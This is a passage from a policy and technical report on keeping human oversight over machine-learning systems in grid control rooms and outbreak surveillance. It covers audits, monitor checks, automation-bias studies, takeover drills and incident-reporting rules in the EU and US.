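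An agency with only two confirmed cases a week has worse options.

| Cases a week | Alarm rule | Weeks to alarm if misses rise to 40% | If they rise to 20% | Weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Four misses | 1.6 | 8.3 | 78 |
| 10 | Three misses | 1.2 | 3.1 | 14 |
| 2 | Two misses | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | One miss | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 2 | Running score | 4.9 | 19 | 106 |

If the agency audits two cases a week, it can have either a slow alarm or one that sounds falsely every five weeks. The running score in the last row does somewhat better because it carries over results from earlier weeks. Each miss adds three points and each detected case subtracts one, the score never drops below zero, and an alarm sounds at seven. Five small agencies that use the same system could also pool their cases and audit ten a week, which would work well for detecting a fault that affects all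 of them.

The audit takes much longer to find a blind spot that affects few people. If the system starts to miss every case in a community that accounts for 5% of all cases, the overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 14.5%. With ten cases a week, the alarm then takes about 22 weeks on average to go off. To find such problems sooner, the agency has to draw extra cases from the communities where it suspects them.

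### Checking the monitor

A monitor can fail silently too, as the alarm program did before the 2003 blackout. To catch this, the monitor can send a regular message that it is running, and a separate computer can raise an alarm when the message doesn't arrive. But a monitor can keep sending these messages after it has stopped checking for problems. A better test is to send a known problem through the whole chain. For example, staff can insert an invented outbreak report each day, labelled so that nobody acts on it publicly, and check that an alert reaches the person on duty.

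The Energy Networks Association reports that the British solar forecast was available more than 99.5% of the time, which allows for up to 44 hours a year without it. A wrong forecast still counts as available, so this figure can't reveal silent errors.

Results that are too good can also be a sign of a broken monitor. In the audit above, a healthy system has a 35% chance of no misses in a given week, but only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of no misses eight weeks in a row. The system may have improved, or someone may be drawing the audited cases from the system's own alerts, so that the audit includes only cases the system caught.

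The records used as ground truth also need checking. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their automatic labels by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if all 35 labels were right, the error rate could still be as high as 8% by the formula given earlier for clean records, which is large compared with the 1% to 3% of visits that involve sepsis.

### Controlling updates

A trial's results apply only to the version of the model that was tested, so Dutta and colleagues kept the model's version and settings unchanged throughout their shadow trial. If a supplier updates its model every month, no customer can complete a one-year trial of any version. Operators' contracts should therefore prevent the supplier from changing the model without their consent and allow them to go back to the previous version. CISA's guidance also says suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that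 a system can give improper advice.

An update is any change that could alter the outputs. Besides retraining, this includes a new weather feed, a different alert threshold, a reworded instruction to a language model, or a new file format like the one that made the kidney model fail.

After each update, testers should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose an old scanner finds 180 of 200 past outbreaks and the new one finds 184. The new one could have gained 14 outbreaks but lost 10 that the old one found. If all 10 were reported in one language, the update has created a blind spot. Testers should also keep a permanent collection of past failures and run every new version on it. The new version should then run in shadow for a few weeks before it goes to one site, and later to the rest.

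Refusing updates can also leave an organisation with a worse model. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, although the second had been available for almost three years and did better at all four sites they tested.

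## Keeping people able to spot errors and take over

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person to approve an action, check an alert or restart the old method. To catch a wrong output, that person needs information that doesn't come from the system, enough time to use it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse.

### What an overseer needs

| | Grid operator, with minutes | Epidemiologist, with days |
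|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Measured flows, a separate power-flow calculation, a call to a neighbouring control room | The original article, a call to the clinic, a laboratory result |
| Time | Enough to check one or two options | Enough for each alert, but not for every discarded article |
| Skill | Running the grid without recommendations | Judging a report in its local context and checking the analysis behind it |
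| Authority | Rejecting a cheaper plan or cutting demand without asking a manager | Ordering a test when the scanner shows nothing |

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who monitors the grid at five-minute intervals while an AI assistant recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. The dispatcher sees the predicted effect of each action and the assistant's confidence, and can simulate the action with ordinary power-flow software. Suppose an overload will trip a line in 15 minutes, switching takes four minutes, and simulating each plan takes three (these times are invented). If five minutes pass before the next reading shows the problem, the dispatcher has six minutes left to simulate plans, which is enough for two. If the assistant offers five, the dispatcher can't check them all. If the simulation uses the same forecast as the assistant,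 it will also repeat any error in that forecast. Dispatchers may have even less time in the future, since Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, expect renewable energy to bring more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins.

An epidemiologist usually has time to call a clinic, but confirmed results arrive so late that it is hard to develop a sense of when the scanner is wrong.

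Staff who have the authority to reject an AI recommendation may still accept it if rejecting it requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Control rooms could reduce the incentive to accept by requiring the same short note for either decision.

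### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. There is hardly any direct evidence about it from grid control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support there as "still in its infancy".

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends how to fix N-1 violations. The only participant, an experienced power engineer in a simulated control room, often ignored it. The tool identified places by number instead of substation name, and its advice differed from normal practice. The engineer did about equally well with and without it. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson,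 Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a person using a recommender scored better on control actions than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, but worse than the person alone in 43%.

Medical experiments have measured automation bias more directly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

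In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output. For half of the physicians, researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups received AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without it.

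Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and rejected correct advice more often than that. On easy tasks, cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had about 61% lower odds of following wrong advice than the public, after adjusting for other differences. A background in AI made no clear difference, which also suggests that general AI training is not enough.

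The choice of participants may explain much of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing work that resembled their own found weaker bias or none. Grid operators are experts with a lot at stake, so they may behave more like the participants in those studies. But none of these experiments reproduces a control room where a system has been right every day for a year.

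People can also misuse advice without trusting it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An epidemiologist could make the second mistake with an outbreak scanner. Suppose a news article leads the epidemiologist to put the chance of an outbreak at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the scanner then flags the same article. If the epidemiologist treats the flag as new evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, they become 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. But if the scanner has no information beyond the article, the estimate should stay near 20%.

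Research on epidemiologists has looked more at how they use AI than at whether they catch its errors. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, Smith, Girin and colleagues (2026) surveyed field epidemiologists in training in Canada, Europe and the United States in late 2024. Of the 105 who replied, 66% used AI for their work but only one in five had received training in it, according to CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs*. Among users, 91% asked it for help with coding errors and 75% used it to write code. A mistake in such code could produce a plausible but wrong case count, and someone who can't write the code without help may struggle to find the mistake.

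### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Explanations can help people catch errors, but they can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong. By these figures, the feedback improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. In a blind spot, however, the AI may be wrong every time, in which case the feedback would only lower accuracy.

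The form of an explanation also seems to matter. Radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong advice when it listed possible diagnoses. This may be because they could check each step against the image. To allow similar checks, a grid assistant could state the flow it expects on each line, and an outbreak scanner could show the sentence that triggered an alert.

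A system's own confidence score is least useful in a blind spot, where the score can be high and the answer wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a score from outside the system. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

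The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other models could probably recognise them. If all the models shared a natural blind spot, the traffic light might be green next to a wrong answer, and the physician would have even less reason to check.

Another approach is to have people think about a case before they see the AI's advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three versions of this, and none significantly improved overall performance. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they were already unsure. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed some of its correct answers.

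### Too many alarms

About 140 transmission control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). One storm can set off alarms faster than anyone can read them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten alarms arrive each minute and an operator can handle two, in order of arrival. After five minutes 40 are waiting, and the next alarm will wait 20 minutes, even if it is the most urgent. If only one alarm in 20 is urgent and software puts those first, the operator can reach them almost at once.

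Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this kind of help in a simulated chemical plant. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. One had no aids, the second had software that prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well. In two simpler faults, the AI assistant helped people react and recover faster. In the third fault, which caused a flood of alarms, prioritising alarms reduced errors but the assistant had no clear effect on them. Each group had just over 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the assistant. Prioritising alarms can also hide an unfamiliar one from the operator if the software ranks it too low.

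False alerts do harm more slowly, as staff learn that alerts are usually wrong. In the earlier example of a country with 500 districts, only about one alert in 23 was real. Staff would see a real alert every 16 days on average, with an 11% chance of going five weeks without one. Staff who start skipping alerts after such a run are responding reasonably to experience, but they may skip the alert for the next outbreak.

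This can make a less sensitive setting the better choice. The program in that example detects 90% of outbreaks, but if tired staff check only half of its alerts at random, they will find 45%. A stricter setting detects 78% and produces a quarter as many false alerts. If staff then check every alert, they will find all 78%. In that case, the stricter setting finds more outbreaks whenever staff would check less than about 87% of the alerts under the looser one. Agencies should therefore measure how many alerts staff investigate, as well as how many the program gets right.

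### Skill loss

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The centres used the AI only on some days, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, the rate was 25.3%, no clear improvement on the rate before its introduction.

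The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the decline. The patients differed, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. A more serious problem is that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have spent less time examining each patient's bowel, but the study had no data on this. Two of the centres started with high rates, so part of their decline could be a return to normal after a lucky period. The doctors also knew when the AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

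Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. They analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023, half of them with AI. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. The study followed doctors for much longer than the Polish one. Like that study, it was observational, and it covered only one hospital. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds the result reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

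The two studies leave it uncertain whether the effect exists and, if so, how large it is. In both, doctors still worked without AI part of the time. A grid operator who uses a machine-learning forecast on every shift doesn't get that practice, so a good result from the Japanese hospital may not apply to the control room.

### Two arguments about human oversight

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand how to automate and leave the rest, which tend to be the hardest, to the operator. The operator also has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But people are poor at watching a process in which little happens, and their skills fade without use. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks the feel for the process that comes from having recently controlled it. Bainbridge added that the first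 operators of an automated plant may cope because they learned the job by hand, but later operators will not have done so. Because the most reliable systems give operators the least practice, they may need the most spending on training.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person can then be blamed for the algorithm's errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

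Bainbridge proposed that organisations provide the missing practice through simulators and regular periods of manual control. This works for failures that trainers can imagine. It is less convincing for a blind spot nobody has found, although practice in running the grid without a forecast is useful whatever made the forecast wrong. A simple automatic fallback can also take over some tasks, leaving people less to do in an emergency.

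Green's main point is that an agency should have evidence that oversight works before relying on it. Critics can point to experts who do help, such as the operators who usually outperformed the recommender alone, and argue that removing them because they miss some errors would leave those errors with no check at all. But this reply doesn't address the need for evidence. Requiring a person to approve an action doesn't provide that evidence, but takeover drills can if the person who chooses the scenarios doesn't benefit from a good result.

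### A takeover drill

In a takeover drill, organisers switch off the learned system and measure how well staff manage with the fallback. The details below are illustrative.

Grid crews should start with drills in a simulator. A crew works through a replay of a cold winter day, and at six in the morning the instructor removes the load forecast without warning. The crew switches to the fallback forecast and draws up a new schedule. Observers record how long this takes, how far off the fallback forecast is, and whether the schedule breaks the N-1 rule. In another run, the instructor leaves the forecast on but makes it 3,000 megawatts too low, to test whether the crew notices a silent error. Once crews pass in the simulator, the operator can repeat the first drill on the real grid in mild weather, with extra reserve and a separate team that can stop it.

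A health agency can hide its outbreak scanner's output from analysts for two weeks while they read a prepared list of sources. The scanner keeps running, and a duty officer passes on any alert that may be real. Organisers plant 20 invented reports and reveal that they are fake before anyone outside the agency acts on them. They record how many the analysts find, how long each takes to find, and how much other work the analysts drop. Later, when the analysts are using the scanner again, the organisers make it discard everything in one language and count the days until somebody notices.

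The agency and the grid operator should set limits before the drill, when nobody knows the result.

| | Grid control room | Health agency |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A usable schedule within 60 minutes | All listed sources read within one working day |
| Errors | Forecast error smaller than the reserve, and a schedule that meets the N-1 rule | At least 16 of 20 planted reports found |
| Silent error | Crew notices while it can still start enough plants | Staff notice within two weeks |

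Passing a drill is limited evidence that staff can spot errors or take over. If analysts find 16 of 20 reports, the 95% interval for their true detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. After twelve successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%, by the formula used earlier for clean records. Drills also need to last as long as a repair might take.

Repeated drills can also measure skill loss. A utility could randomly assign half of its crews to work one shift a month without the learned forecast, then compare their drill results with the other crews' after a year. This design would avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy studies, although a utility with only six crews would need to pool its results with those of other utilities.

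If staff miss any of the limits, a grid operator or health agency should not rely more on the system, give it more authority or dismiss anyone who still knows the old method until staff pass a new drill. It can't simply switch the system off, because the drill has just shown that staff can't manage without it. In the meantime, a grid operator can run the fallback alongside the learned forecast every day and hold enough reserve to cover the larger of the two forecasts. A health agency can keep its scanner on while more analysts read the listed sources by hand.

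## Reporting failures and meeting legal duties

When staff find an error, other users of the same system can learn from it only if someone records and shares it. Few laws require this for machine-learning systems. The closest rules mostly apply after an outage, an intrusion or an injury, so they don't cover errors that did no visible harm.

### What a useful report contains

A good report lets an outsider test another system for the same fault. The table gives two invented examples. In the first, demand peaks at 50,000 megawatts on a freezing evening, and the forecast is 7,500 megawatts too low. The operator uses 2,500 megawatts of reserve, imports 3,000 and pays large customers to reduce their demand by 2,000, so nobody loses power. In the second, a health department's outbreak model misses three weeks of cases in one county.

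| What to record | Load forecast | Outbreak model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 42,500 MW for 18:00, with a range of 41,000 to 44,000 | "No unusual activity" for three weeks |
| Version and inputs | Model refitted in October; weather forecast as received at noon | Model version, alert threshold and the clinic notes it received |
| Conditions | Hard frost on a public holiday | A large clinic had begun to write its notes in Spanish |
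| Who acted on it | Scheduling software, then an engineer who let a spare plant start repairs | An epidemiologist who told a worried doctor that nothing unusual was going on |
| How staff found it | Metered demand rose above the forecast at 14:00 | A laboratory result in the fourth week |
| What limited the harm | Reserve, imports and paid cuts, with no reserve left at the peak | The doctor ordered a test anyway |

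The last row matters most for a near miss, an error that could have done harm but didn't. If the report said only "no customers affected", a reader would not learn that losing one more plant would have caused a shortage. The second row is often the hardest to fill in, because the operator must have stored the inputs as they arrived. One expert quoted earlier thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had received and done.

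Reporting near misses also reveals a pattern sooner. Suppose five operators use the same forecast, each has one miss of this size a year, and one miss in 20 leads to an outage. If they report only outages, the first report comes after four years on average. If they report every miss, they have about five reports after the first year, probably enough to notice that the misses all happened on frosty holidays.

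### Why silent errors go unreported

Many silent errors go unreported because nobody discovers them. When staff do notice an error, they may blame something else, such as an odd cold spell or a slow laboratory. An operator that traces the error to the model has little reason to tell anyone, since a report can attract regulators and lawsuits while mostly benefiting other companies. The supplier could compare its customers' experiences, but it has a commercial reason not to disclose what it learns.

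Some errors drop out at each step of reporting, and these losses compound. If staff notice 40% of errors, trace half of those to the model and report a fifth of the ones they trace, outsiders hear of 4% of all errors. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

Public databases can't fill the gap if they depend on news coverage, because they leave out silent errors that never reached the news. They can also include events in which no learned system produced a wrong output. For example, *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes batteries and generators that wore out because the power demand of AI computing swings so sharply. The entry's AI-generated labels still class it as an AI incident. These problems are another reason not to take much comfort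 from the lack of any large blackout officially blamed on a learned system.

### When the EU AI Act covers a grid system

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system used in the electricity supply can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, address what counts as high-risk. They are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

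McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions for classifying a system as high-risk. The supplier must intend the system as a safety component, the system must serve the management or operation of certain infrastructure (including the electricity supply), and the government must have designated the company that uses it as a "critical entity". A program that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or load distribution is high-risk, but a demand forecast that helps optimise the grid is not, as long as core safety functions "are handled separately". According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, having a person approve the output doesn't change the classification, because it depends only on the system's intended purpose.

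A load forecast that determines the reserve is hard to classify under this test. The operator may have bought it to save money, but the reserve exists to prevent blackouts. Even if the N-1 check on the next day's schedule is a separate program, it may use the same wrong forecast, as in the earlier example of a misled guard.

A later amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefines "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the preamble, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation do not meet the first condition. A supplier of load forecasts could rely on that exclusion, but a regulator could reply that a badly wrong forecast endangers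 people whatever its purpose. The May guidelines were drafted before this definition became law.

The third condition means that the same program can be high-risk at one company but not at another. McCann FitzGerald adds that a company does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, although it can use the purchase contract to require compliance with the high-risk rules. Without such a clause, a supplier might not know that it has legal duties.

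### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. A draft guide to the duty, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), lists four outcomes that make an incident serious:

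- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The system can cause the outcome directly or indirectly. The deadline for a report is two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

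The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts. Spain, for example, restored power within 16 hours of its April 2025 blackout. The deaths would still have met the first criterion if a high-risk AI system had contributed to them. A near miss does not meet any of the four criteria.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. According to the preamble, the reason was delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

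This postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, duties the Omnibus doesn't address also keep their original dates. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force already, but it applies to suppliers of high-risk systems, and the section that defines those systems is postponed. The most natural reading is that no supplier of a grid system has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

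The postponed sections also include two duties that would make such reports possible: high-risk systems must keep logs, and companies using them must tell the supplier about serious incidents.

A system already in use by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. It is unclear whether refitting a load forecasting model every season would count as a significant change. If it did, operators would have a reason to keep an outdated model.

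Disease surveillance is not among the eight areas of high-risk use that Cuatrecasas lists. The other route to high-risk status is through regulated products such as medical devices, but software that estimates illness in a population, without assessing individual patients, is not normally a medical device.

An outbreak scanner built on a large general-purpose model might come under a different rule. The law firm Freshfields notes that makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025. But the maker of the underlying model will rarely learn that a health agency missed an outbreak.

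### Federal rules in the United States

No federal rule for power grids or disease surveillance appears to require a report just because a learned system was wrong.

Grid operators must report certain events to NERC within about a day under its standard EOP-004, and the Department of Energy has a similar form with shorter deadlines. For a large company, the events include an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of customer demand for at least 15 minutes. Operators must also report deliberately disconnecting 100 megawatts or more in an emergency, appealing to the public to save electricity, reducing voltage by 3% across the system, or completely losing a control room's monitoring for half an hour. These are all things that happen to the grid, so a wrong forecast has to be reported only if it leads to one of them, and even then the report may describe the outage without mentioning the forecast.

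Cyber-incident rules apply only when there is an intruder. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA proposed that rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to 2026. Even with the rule in force, a wrong output caused by an ordinary blind spot would not be reportable, because the Act covers events that compromise information or computers "without lawful authority". The same output could be reportable if someone had poisoned the model's training data, but the operator would first have to discover the poisoning.

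The rules for medical devices come closer to covering wrong outputs. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again, which makes some near misses reportable.

These rules have gaps even for hospital software. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. It's unclear whether a blind spot counts as a malfunction, since a model can meet its promised average accuracy and still fail for one group of patients. The rules normally don't cover outbreak models at all, because these models don't diagnose or treat individual patients.

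### New York asks what utilities use

New York's order of 17 September 2026 requires utilities to submit the inventory of AI systems described earlier, along with their AI policies and procedures, even if no system has failed. The Public Service Commission will compare the policies and procedures with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", Utility Dive reports. The commission's stated reason is that errors, bias, cyberattacks and other weaknesses could harm the safety and reliability of the state's infrastructure.

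The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and specify whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due in mid-November. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also bring risks. Neither National Grid nor Consolidated Edison objected in these accounts. National Grid said it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the inventory. Consolidated Edison described its uses of AI to Utility Dive and said it would keep evaluating opportunities.

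Neither account of the order mentions a duty to report errors. A utility could list its load forecast every six months without ever reporting that the forecast had missed a winter peak. The inventory could still help with common-mode failures if the filings name suppliers and weather feeds, because the commission could then see which utilities share them and would make errors at the same time.

Officials in neighbouring Connecticut want something similar. On 13 October, the attorney general, William Tong, and the consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to open a review of utilities' AI use (Roman, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). The petition is not yet a rule, but under it utilities would have to report each system's objectives and how much human oversight it has, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer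 Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. The review would cover subjects including load forecasting, storm response and outside suppliers.

### NIST's planned profile

NIST began work in April 2026 on a voluntary guide for critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) say the guide should help operators tell their suppliers what they need from a trustworthy system and should establish shared definitions across sectors. One of their examples is a diagnostic assistant with an "AI bill of materials", a list of its components. Such a list would help an operator find out whether a fault reported elsewhere affects its own system.

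In its concept note for the profile, NIST invites readers to point out gaps in existing guidance but includes no item on reporting failures. The profile's web page, *Concept Note*, dated 7 April, has the note and a mailing list but no draft of the profile.

### Two failures under the rules

The two invented failures from the start of the section show how little these rules would catch.

| Rule | Forecast 7,500 MW too low, no outage | Outbreak model misses three weeks of cases |
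|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report: none of the four outcomes occurred, and the forecast may not be high-risk | No report: disease surveillance is not a listed use |
| NERC and Department of Energy event rules | No report: nobody lost power and the operator made no public appeal | Does not apply |
| US cyber-incident law | No report: no intruder | No report: no intruder |
| US medical-device rules | Does not apply | Normally no report: the model is not a device |
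| New York's order | A New York utility would list the forecast, but apparently not the error | Does not cover health departments |

In the United States, the grid operator would probably have to tell its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees grid operations across the region, that it was running short. The coordinator might then declare an energy emergency. The declaration would warn neighbouring grid operators that day, but it wouldn't require anyone to explain the forecast. In Europe, grid operators classify incidents on a common scale and report them to their association, ENTSO-E. The scale includes some losses of reserve, so a European operator might have to report a near miss like this one under rules that aren't about AI.

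If the same forecast error had left the operator 300 megawatts short, and the operator had disconnected that much demand, it would have had to report to both NERC and the Department of Energy.

No such threshold exists for the outbreak model. Doctors and laboratories must report the cases to the health department, but the department has no duty to tell anyone that its model missed them, though it could choose to tell the supplier and other states that use the model. EU countries must alert one another to a serious cross-border health threat within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, but that period does not start while the model's failure to flag the threat keeps them unaware of it.

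### Mandatory reports or voluntary guidance

Tong and Coleman argue for compulsory disclosure. Tong says companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can understand and control the risks, and that regulators need to know exactly where and how utilities use it. Their press release mentions California wildfires that grew ten times larger than predicted by an AI forecast used by a utility there, but it doesn't name the fires or the utility. They also cite reports that conventional weather models forecast a storm last February better than AI models did, but concede that it's unclear whether any utility in the north-east had relied on AI to forecast it. These examples are better support for an inquiry than for any particular rule.

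The European Commission expects Article 73 to reveal risks early and make suppliers accountable (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). But the article can't reveal many risks early, because it requires reports only after death or irreversible disruption.

NIST and CISA have so far chosen voluntary guidance for AI in infrastructure. Such guidance is quicker to revise than binding rules, and it avoids fixing definitions in law before anyone knows which ones work. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers found the burden of complying with binding rules heavier than expected, partly because the technical standards were late. Under such rules, a small utility might also spend time on paperwork instead of testing.

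Experience with the grid supports making some rules mandatory. NERC's reliability rules were voluntary at the time of the August 2003 blackout, and the Task Force that investigated it found that FirstEnergy had broken several of them. The Task Force recommended making the rules binding, and Congress did so in 2005.

NERC's later rules for reporting cyber incidents show that a reporting duty can still fail if its threshold is too high. Companies had to report only incidents that had disrupted important grid functions, and for 2015 and 2016 they reported none. FERC did not take this as proof that the grid was safe from hackers, and in 2018 it ordered NERC to include attempted intrusions as well. A rule for learned systems that counted only outages would probably also produce no reports.

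Aviation is the best argument for leaving part of the reporting system voluntary. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early because its pilots had misunderstood their clearance. It hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but not TWA's.

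In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for such near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the regulator that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected around two million reports. Because people choose whether to report, the reports don't measure how common a mistake is. Nobody can say how much of aviation's improved safety is due to them, but they show that many people will report their own errors if it is safe to do so. Reporting is still compulsory for accidents and certain serious incidents.

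Grid operators and health agencies could divide reports in the same way. Regulators would require a report when a measurable error passes a set limit, even if the error did no harm, and an independent body would collect all other reports in confidence. For a load forecast, the natural limit is the reserve, because meters show afterwards whether the shortfall exceeded it. For an outbreak model, the limit could be several weeks of confirmed cases above the predicted range.

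The limit determines how much work the rule creates. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the reserve covers two standard deviations, an operator would file about eight reports a year. With three standard deviations, it would file one every two years. Extreme errors are more common in practice than under a bell curve, so a regulator should estimate the number of reports from past forecasts before setting the limit.
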